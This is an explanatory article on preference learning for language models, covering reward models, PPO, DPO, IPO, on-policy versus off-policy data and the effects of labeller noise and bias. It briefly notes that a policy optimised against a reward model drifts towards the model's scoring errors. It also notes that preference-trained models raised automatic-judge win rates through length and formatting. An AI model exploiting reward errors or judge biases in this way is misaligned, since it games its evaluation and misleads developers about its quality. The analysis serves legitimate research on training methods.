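# On-policy and off-policy preference learning: how fixed datasets pass labeller bias and poor data into a language model

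## How a language model is trained on comparisons

Preference learning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions from worked examples. Someone compares two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, and training then raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Developers use comparisons partly because judging responses is often easier than writing them, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The two responses can come fresh from the model in training or from a dataset collected earlier, whose responses may have come from quite different models. With a stored dataset, any fault in the responses or the judgments can pass into the new model.

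A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. This product is very small for a response of a few hundred tokens, so researchers mostly work with ratios and logarithms of it. They call the model in training a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

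### One comparison, from prompt to label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. One of its sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Suppose the model writes two stories. Story A is plain but does everything the prompt requires. Story B is longer and livelier, but the bear never goes home. A labeller reads both and picks A. This adds one *preference pair* to the dataset: the prompt, story A marked as chosen, and story B marked as rejected.

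OpenAI's labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Each pair records which response the labeller preferred, but not why or by how much.

Another labeller might well have preferred story B. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any method that learns from such labels needs an account of how quality and chance together produce them. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

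P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If story A's reward is one point higher than story B's, labellers should pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. If p is the probability that labellers pick A, the difference in reward is the log-odds of that preference, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

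Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities this formula gives, because they depend only on the difference between rewards. The formula also implies that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, though real people's choices may not follow this pattern.

The model also helps interpret the agreement figure of 72.6%. Two labellers who each independently pick the better response 73% of the time agree on only about 61% of pairs. If every pair had the same gap in reward, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.6. This conversion is rough because real pairs range from obvious to nearly tied. It also assumes that labellers agree only because one response is better, though they could also agree because they have similar tastes.

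### The reward model and reinforcement learning

The pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues used has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good responses to prompts and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. InstructGPT used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The later stages start from the fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the *reference model*.

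The second stage turns the comparisons into a scoring function. Developers take the fine-tuned model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and train the network to output a single number for a prompt and a response. This is the *reward model*. For each pair the training minimises

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. With the chosen response one point ahead the loss is 0.31, and with it one point behind, 1.31. Fitting the scores this way is simply maximum-likelihood estimation of the Bradley-Terry model. When Ouyang and colleagues tested such models on the preferences of labellers whose data they had left out, the models predicted 69.6% of choices correctly, against 72.4% for labellers they had trained on. Neither figure is far from the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves.

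Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the policy writes again. No person judges these new responses, so everything depends on the reward model's scores for text that may look unlike the text it learned from. Somewhere the scores will be wrong, and a policy under enough pressure to raise its score will move towards the errors. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, give exactly this reason for the usual remedy, a penalty on distance from the reference model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the goal is to maximise

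average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the *KL divergence*. To compute it, take the logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) for each response and average over the responses that the policy itself would write. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two possible responses even chances and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37.

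The number β (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β allows large changes. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves some variety in the policy's answers, which might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses an algebraic result to pursue the same goal without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

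Begin with the penalised objective and suppose, for the moment, that the reward is known. The best policy, out of all possible distributions over responses, has a simple form:

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, πᵣ, gives each response the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by a normaliser, Z(x), that makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of πᵣ, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ πᵣ). The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the second term, which is never positive, reaches zero. This happens only when π equals πᵣ.

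The formula also shows how strongly β affects the best policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy with β = 1 is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to produce the better response as the other. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, it is e^10 times, or about 22,000 times, as likely.

None of this yields a practical recipe yet, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But one can turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

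r(x, y) = β log[πᵣ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

So a reward function and its best policy carry the same information, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference through the policy and the reference model alone:

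P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[πᵣ(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − β log[πᵣ(B | x)/π₀(B | x)])

The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of πᵣ and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x)])

The quantity β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] is the *implicit reward* of a response. It is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. At the start the policy and the reference model are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of story A and halves that of story B. With β = 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 · log 4, about 0.14, and the fitted chance of preferring A rises only from 50% to 53%. To fit a 73%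 preference, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by that same factor of 22,000. Small changes in the probability of each token can produce a factor this large, because a story has hundreds of tokens and the changes multiply.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, then for any reward function, some policy represents it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. However, the equivalence with the older pipeline holds only at the ideal optimum. In theory the methods all seek the same policy, as Tajwar and colleagues put it, but reaching it would take complete coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation, so the choice of method matters when the dataset is finite.

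What a single training step does is easiest to see from the gradient, the direction in which the step moves the policy's parameters. For one pair, a step that lowers the loss follows

β · σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen) · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, currently gives to the order opposite to the label. It starts at one half, falls towards zero as the policy comes to fit the label, and approaches one if the policy ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one. Pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label therefore get the most weight, even when the label is wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

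Training can make both responses less likely, even though the loss pushes the preferred one up and the rejected one down. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it still falls if both drop but the rejected response's drops further. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that this often happens in practice.

### Why DPO spread, and what it takes for granted

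PPO needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a fourth network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. It also has to generate text throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and its loss fits in a few lines of code. It never samples from the policy, so it can train entirely on text collected beforehand.

Rafailov and colleagues' first results for DPO were encouraging but limited to models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence. The researchers could not get the available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the untuned model from which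 their DPO training had started, so they compared DPO with a stand-in that drew 128 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

Timing also helped. The paper appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course that many groups were then struggling to reproduce the full pipeline in the open, and that most models their makers called "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning. Researchers took until about the autumn to find the right data and settings for DPO, when open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research. DPO is still widely used, though Lambert now says reinforcement learning gives slightly better results.

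In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference model, collect labels on them and then train. But Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets, and they did so themselves. Their dialogue data consisted of about 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic, each ending in a pair of responses from an unidentified large model. They therefore first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses, so that the reference model would assign such text a higher probability. This reduces but does not remove the mismatch between the model and its data.

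DPO also inherits an assumption from the reward-model pipeline, described by Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) in *BA-DPO*, that each comparison is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap between two responses. Noise means that a labeller sometimes picks the worse response. Lack of bias means that these errors follow the Bradley-Terry curve and favour no particular kind of response, so that with enough labels the estimated gap converges to the true one. Ferrara and colleagues say this assumption rarely holds, since labellers share preferences for such things as length. Developers can test a separate reward model before they train a policy against it, whereas DPO fits the labels and changes the policy in a single step.

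### AlpacaEval 2 and the length-controlled win rate

Researchers need another round of comparisons to find out whether preference training has improved a model, and they commonly use another language model to make them. AlpacaEval, a widely used test that works this way, has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then compares each pair of answers and outputs its probability of preferring the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the *win rate*, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

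The judge strongly favoured long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, changing only the instructions about length. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

The length correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing the win rate gives an estimate of what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. After the correction, the baseline model's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The largest falls in rank were among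 open models that had gone through preference training, which suggests that some of their earlier gains came from writing longer answers.

This *length-controlled win rate* is the main score of AlpacaEval 2, as used in *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on combining improvements to preference optimization. It also matches human opinion more closely than the uncorrected score does. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 before the correction. However, the correction only accounts for length. Dubois and colleagues mention that other features, such as lists, also influence automatic judges, and a model that has learned to format its answers in ways that the judge rates highly can still score higher.

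## What on-policy and off-policy mean

The terms on-policy and off-policy come from reinforcement learning and predate its use on language models. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the *target policy*, which is the policy being improved, from the *behaviour policy*, which acts and so produces the training data. Learning is on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy if they differ. For instance, a robot that learns from recordings of a human operator learns off-policy. In preference learning, the target policy is the language model being trained and the behaviour policy is whatever wrote the responses.

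*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a definition for preference pairs. Let πₜ be the policy after t updates. The next update is on-policy if both responses in the pair are samples from πₜ, and off-policy otherwise. The same response can therefore be on-policy at one step and off-policy at the next. Because the definition applies to a single update, calling a whole method "on-policy" is often an approximation.

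The DPO loss for a pair does not depend on the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) count this among DPO's advantages in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. But training minimises the average loss over many pairs, and the behaviour policy determines which pairs occur and how often. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) could therefore run a comparison that kept the loss function the same and changed only the source of the responses.

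Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a 50% chance. Training then moves the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. Two samples from the reference model differ half the time, so half of the stored pairs compare A with B. Two samples from the current policy differ only 18% of the time. The other pairs contain the same response twice, usually A, and DPO learns nothing from them. In real training, A would be a large family of similar responses, and most pairs sampled from the current policy would compare two responses from that family.

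### On-policy is not the same as online

"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe who wrote the responses in a preference pair, while "online" and "offline" describe whether data collection continues during training. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls training offline if the developer cannot ask the labeller for further judgments while it runs. Neither pair of terms identifies the labeller, who could be a person, an AI judge or a reward model in any of these settings.

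Researchers often use "on-policy" and "online" interchangeably because the usual methods are either both or neither. Guo and colleagues even include fresh sampling in their definition of online learning, though they add that online training can be off-policy if it also uses stored data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the distinctions separate in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. They organise the survey by who generated the text, and warn that this is a separate question from whether the dataset is fixed.

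Training can easily be online but off-policy. For example, a developer could keep collecting new judgments throughout training, but on a stronger model's responses. More commonly, developers keep old responses and train on them again. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems. Its method keeps one growing store of solutions from the current policy, earlier versions of the policy, the reference model and a larger model. An automatic checker scores every solution, so the labeller is the same whichever model wrote it.

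The opposite combination, on-policy but offline, can hardly last. A fixed dataset cannot follow a policy that changes with every update.

### How the main methods work

DPO on a public dataset is off-policy because other models or people wrote the responses. It is also offline because the responses were labelled before training began and no new data is added during training.

Online DPO with an AI judge is at the other end. Guo and colleagues' version repeats a short loop, starting with a policy identical to the reference model:

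1. Draw a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask the judge, a separate language model, which response is better. Ask again with the order reversed and average the two results, because judges tend to favour a particular position.
4. Mark the winner as chosen and the other as rejected, and take one step down the gradient of the DPO loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

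The policy's parameters now affect both the loss and which responses are sampled in step 2. Guo and colleagues ignore the second effect and treat the sampled responses as constants, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary DPO. Their sampling is also not perfectly on-policy, because they use a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely than they are under the policy. The judge has to be a machine because human judges would be too expensive. A visible change in the model's behaviour took about 2,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or about 256,000 comparisons.

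Iterative DPO works in rounds. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train the policy with DPO on a stored set of preference pairs.
2. Use the resulting model to write several responses to each of a new set of prompts.
3. Score the responses with a reward model, and make a pair from the best and the worst.
4. Train again on the old and new pairs together, then return to step 2 if another round is wanted.

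In their experiment, the stored set had 10,000 prompts with human labels, and the model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 more prompts. They ran all four steps only once.

Versions of iterative DPO differ in which reference model they use. Dong and colleagues keep the original model throughout, whereas *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the model from the previous round. This choice changes the training objective. An ideal round of DPO multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), apart from the normaliser. If each round updates the reference, these factors multiply, so three rounds give e^(3r/β), the same as a single round with β a third as large. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, remark that updating the reference model makes the method resemble algorithms that maximise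 the reward with no KL penalty.

Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model, as in the InstructGPT pipeline, is harder to classify as on-policy or off-policy because the reward model scores new responses but was trained on older human comparisons.

| Method | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Does collection continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Other models or people | People or an AI judge, before training | No |
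| Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model | The current policy, or one a few updates old | A reward model fitted to earlier comparisons | New responses and scores, but no new comparisons |
| Iterative DPO | The policy at the start of each round, plus any stored pairs | Usually a reward model | Once per round |
| Online DPO with an AI judge | The current policy | A language model asked to compare | At every update |

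### Sampling, reuse and the negative gradient

Tajwar and colleagues group methods by whether the training algorithm samples new responses from the policy (*on-policy sampling*), whether it makes more than one update on the same fresh response (*sample reuse*), and whether it explicitly pushes down the probability of some responses (a *negative gradient*).

DPO has a negative gradient because its loss pushes down the probability of the rejected response. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, gets one by subtracting the average reward from each response's reward. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3, their adjusted rewards are −1, 0 and 1, so the update pushes down the probability of the worst response even though its original score was positive. Other methods only imitate good responses. They may train on the chosen response alone, on the best of N samples, or on all samples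 with more weight on those that score higher (reward-weighted regression).

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO and close variants | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Supervised training on chosen responses | No | Not applicable | No |
| Offline best-of-N and reward-weighted regression | No | Not applicable | No |
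| Online best-of-N and reward-weighted regression | Yes | Yes | No |

DPO has a "no" under on-policy sampling because people usually run it without fresh samples, though its loss allows them. Tajwar and colleagues also tested an on-policy version, which samples several responses, ranks them with a reward model and applies the DPO loss to pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses. This version combines on-policy sampling with a negative gradient, and they found that the two have complementary benefits.

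They also treat being off-policy as a matter of degree, which they control by changing how many responses they sample before updating and how many times they go over the same batch. With 256 responses in the batch and 64 in each update, the policy makes four updates before it samples again, so the last update uses responses that are three updates old. PPO partly protects against stale responses by taking the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, and limiting how much an update can gain from changing that ratio.

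The table has no column for the labeller. DPO on careful expert judgments and DPO on the verdicts of a judge that favours long answers are in the same row, so the table cannot help trace a labeller's bias.

### Hard cases

The original DPO recipe uses a dataset sampled from the reference model. Training starts from that same model, so the first update is on-policy. Every later update is off-policy because the policy has changed since the data were sampled. Guo and colleagues describe an initial gap between the source of the data and the starting policy, and a gradual gap that grows as training moves the policy away from its start. Sampling from the reference model closes only the initial gap.

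The gap between the policy and its starting model can gradually become very large. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's 2022 training runs, in which the policy gave a response, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times the probability the starting model gave it. Spread over a 250-token response, that is an increase of only about 10% per token.

"Offline DPO" can therefore refer to two different experiments. In Lanchantin and colleagues' version, the starting model writes the responses, so only the gradual gap is present. Training on a public dataset usually involves both gaps, so comparing it with online DPO measures their combined effect.

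Cheng and colleagues call a response on-policy in the round that produced it and off-policy if they reuse it in a later round. Guo and colleagues' stricter definition makes it on-policy only for the first update of its own round. Yet both their own comparison of methods and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classify iterative DPO as on-policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) concede in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partially online, because data arrive in batches.

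Giving the age of the data is more informative. Lanchantin and colleagues measure it by s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Fully online training has s = 1 and offline training has s = ∞, and they also tested 5, 10 and 100. With Dong and colleagues' settings of two passes in batches of 128, a round of 20,000 pairs gives an s of about 310.

Even this number is incomplete if the training set accumulates across rounds. Kim and colleagues' algorithm trains each round only on the newest batch, whereas the one Dong and colleagues describe trains on everything collected so far. If the rounds were equal in size and there were no stored pairs at the start, two thirds of the third round's training data would come from earlier versions of the policy.

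Suppose a developer pairs a good answer from a dataset, marked as chosen, with a new answer from the policy, marked as rejected. The pair is off-policy because Guo and colleagues' definition of on-policy data requires both responses to come from the current policy. Unless someone compares the two answers, the label is based only on the assumption that the dataset's writer is better than the policy, which becomes less safe as the policy improves.

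**Fresh responses scored by a reward model fitted to old labels.** Researchers disagree most about what to call this case. Guo and colleagues call the reinforcement learning step both online and on-policy, because the policy writes every response and the reward model is always available to score it. Xiong and colleagues call PPO against a fixed reward "offline PPO". Tajwar and colleagues classify the whole approach as *offline model-based reinforcement learning*, a term that in robotics describes training in a simulator learned from recorded data. Here the reward model corresponds to the simulator. The policy can try any response, but the score is always a prediction from the old comparisons.

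The disagreement is about what the policy is supposed to interact with. Training is online if that is the reward model, but offline if it is the people whose preferences the reward model imitates, since they never see the new responses. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the online method trained on newly sampled responses, but they stress that it had no additional human judgments, because its reward signal came from the same preference dataset that the offline method used.

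An AI judge is usually frozen too, but unlike the reward model, it was not trained on the stored comparisons. Its judgments can therefore add information that the dataset lacks, along with biases of their own. Developers can also collect new human judgments between rounds, as Dong and colleagues report that Anthropic did for an early version of Claude and Meta did for Llama 2. Guo and colleagues say that retraining the reward model alongside the policy is feasible in theory but would greatly complicate training and raise its cost.

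## How labels become the model's probabilities

Training turns many thousands of preference labels into probabilities. At commonly used values of β, a modest majority among the labels can become near-certainty in the model. The damage a wrong label can do depends largely on this conversion.

### A 73% preference under DPO

Suppose the model can respond to the earlier prompt about the bear with only two kinds of story, those in which the bear goes home (A) and those in which it doesn't (B). The reference model writes each kind half the time. Labellers compare many A stories with many B stories and prefer A 73% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each kind as a single response.

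Write h for the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The average DPO loss over these comparisons is

−0.73 · log σ(h) − 0.27 · log σ(−h)

The slope of this loss is σ(h) − 0.73, so the loss is lowest where σ(h) = 0.73, which means h = 1. At this optimum, DPO's implicit rewards reproduce the label frequency exactly, but how often the policy writes A also depends on β. Since the reference model is evenly split between A and B, h equals β log[π(A)/π(B)], and the policy writes A e^(1/β) times as often as B. It therefore writes A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1.

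| Labels favouring A | Log-odds | Policy's optimum for A, β = 1 | Policy's optimum for A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | Over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the policy matches the labels only because the reference model was evenly split. If the reference model had written A 10% of the time, the optimal policy would write it 23% of the time at β = 1, but still 99.96% at β = 0.1. With a small β, the labels almost completely override the reference model, and small values are normal. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.03 to 0.1.

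### Why training usually stops short

Few training runs reach this optimum. In the example, each step changes the log-ratio of A to B in proportion to β · (0.73 − σ(h)), which starts small when β is small and shrinks as h approaches its target. Under plain gradient descent, closing a given fraction of the gap in h takes 100 times as many steps at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. Developers also use small steps and go over the data only a few times. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and responses, so training cannot adjust each pair separately.

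Stopping training early can still leave the policy strongly favouring one response. With β = 0.1, a policy halfway to the target, at h = 0.5, already writes A 148 times as often as B, or 99.3% of the time. Reaching the target would only raise this to 99.995%.

Pan and colleagues describe the direction of each training step in an idealised setting where every response's log-ratio can move freely. A step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often. Training can therefore make a good response less likely simply because the policy implies a higher win rate for it than the labels do.

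### A formula for the optimum

The same researchers derive a formula for the optimum that mentions no reward. For a given prompt, let w(y) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and l(y) the share of rejected responses that are y. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · [w(y) / l(y)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". The policy starts from the reference model and favours whatever appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Whether that is also what is good depends entirely on the dataset. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, then l and π₀ cancel, and the optimum is simply the distribution of chosen responses.

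In the bear stories example, if every pair compares an A with a B, A makes up 73% of the chosen responses and 27% of the rejected ones. The ratio w/l is 2.7 for A and 1/2.7 for B, so by the formula, the policy should write A 7.3 times as often as B at β = 1. That gives A a probability of 88%, compared with 73% in the direct calculation.

The discrepancy arises because Pan and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. In the bear data they are completely dependent, because B is rejected whenever A is chosen. The formula would be correct if the draws were independent. With the same frequencies, independent draws would put A on both sides of some pairs and B on both sides of others, and A would be chosen in 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or 88%, of the remaining pairs.

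The error is much smaller if developers sample both responses from the reference model, as in the original DPO recipe. Half the pairs then contain two stories of the same kind. A's share is 61.5% among the chosen responses and 38.5% among the rejected ones. With these shares, the formula gives 72% at β = 1 and about 99.99% at β = 0.1. Both figures are close to the true optimum but not exact.

Pan and colleagues present the formula as holding whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. But independence brings that model back in. If the draws are independent, the chance that y beats y′ when the two meet is

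w(y) · l(y′) / [w(y) · l(y′) + w(y′) · l(y)]

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with log[w(y)/l(y)] as the reward. For real comparisons, where a response's chance of winning depends on its opponent, the formula is best read as a guide to the direction of the change and to the effect of β.

### One label per pair

The 73% in the example came from many comparisons of the same two things, but a real dataset usually has only one label for each pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed why this matters in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose 80% of people would prefer A to B, but the dataset records only one person's choice. The observed frequency is then 100% for A or, one time in five, 100% for B. Even three independent labels would all agree about half the time.

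With a single label, the DPO loss is −log σ(h), which keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimises it. The best fit gives the rejected response zero probability for every β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit. On that scale, raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% is about the same increase as raising one from 50% to 73%.

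In principle, a separate reward model has the same flaw as DPO, because fitting unanimous labels requires an infinite difference in reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* argues that reward models underfit in practice. Developers regularise them, so the difference in reward stays finite and the KL penalty can outweigh it. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this accidental protection, though early stopping can replace some of it.

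How close a real policy comes to this extreme depends on how it generalises. If the network cannot distinguish two pairs, their conflicting labels average out, as they did for the bear stories. A network that can memorise each pair treats every label as certain, and large models trained for several passes over a small dataset are closer to this case.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which replaces the log-odds of a preference with the plain probability. The policy now maximises its chance of beating a response from the behaviour policy, minus the usual KL penalty. A response's reward is its win rate, which can never exceed 1, and so the penalty always counts. For each pair, IPO minimises

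(log[π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x)] − log[π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x)] − 1/(2β))²

The target 1/(2β) comes from how often A and B each win against an even mixture of the two. If A always beats B, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win, A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%. The difference is one half, and dividing it by β gives the target.

At β = 0.1, a single label therefore pulls the log-ratio towards 5 and no further. At 5, the policy writes A 99.3% of the time. When labels conflict, some pull towards +5 and others towards −5, and the optimum is the average over all labels. If 73% of labels favour A, the optimum is 2.3, and the policy writes A 91% of the time, compared with 99.995% under DPO.

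The original evidence for IPO came from simple synthetic examples, with no language model involved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits how far the ratio between the two responses' probabilities can move, but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model. Both responses can therefore become less likely, as under DPO.

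Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose also asking labellers which of two preferences is stronger. Training then requires the gap in implicit reward to be larger for the stronger preference than for the weaker one. When they derived these extra labels from existing scores, one version of the method predicted preferences in held-out data about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. When a language model supplied the labels, they tested only the version that is practical to annotate. It improved the model's responses but not its accuracy in predicting preferences.

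### What random errors do

Suppose that people who understood the task perfectly would prefer A 90% of the time, but that one label in five flips at random through slips and inattention. If ε is the flip rate and p the true preference, the data show

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

which here is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1, or 74%. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. They keep their sign, because the formula moves every preference towards 50% and, as long as fewer than half the labels flip, never past it.

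At the ideal optimum, random errors weaken the policy's preference for A over B but don't reverse it. The noisy labels lead to the same policy as clean labels with a β about twice as large. If β is 0.1, the policy at the optimum writes A about 35,000 times as often as B, instead of 3.5 billion times. B is so rare in both cases that nobody reading the output would notice the difference.

Label flips distort strong preferences the most. With a flip rate of 20%, even a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so the log-odds in the data cannot exceed 1.39. A true preference of 60% appears as 56%, which lowers its log-odds from 0.41 to 0.24. The labels still rank these cases correctly, but they make a decisive difference in quality look moderate.

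Random labelling errors do harm in practice because the number of labels is limited. If each label is flipped with probability ε, the distance between the true preference and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and detecting the preference as reliably takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%. When each pair has only one label, DPO also fits the flipped labels, and it often gives them extra weight because they tend to contradict what the policy has learned from other pairs.

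A bias that labellers share adds to the log-odds instead of shrinking them. Suppose 60% of careful readers would prefer the shorter of two answers, a log-odds of 0.41, and a shared preference for length shifts the log-odds by 1 towards the longer one. The log-odds become −0.59, so only 36% of labels favour the shorter answer. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 36% more precise, so the model learns the wrong preference with greater confidence.

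### Correcting for random flips

If the flip rate is known, one can undo its average effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived such a correction in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let L be the DPO loss for a pair with its true label, and L′ the loss with the two responses swapped. Any recorded label may have flipped, so we cannot tell whether its loss is L or L′. The correction combines the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label, using weights a and b chosen so that the average over random flips equals L.

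With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the combination is aL + bL′. With probability ε the label has flipped and it is aL′ + bL. The average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] · L + [(1 − ε)b + εa] · L′

For this to equal L, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), and so the robust DPO loss is

[(1 − ε) · (loss for the recorded label) − ε · (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

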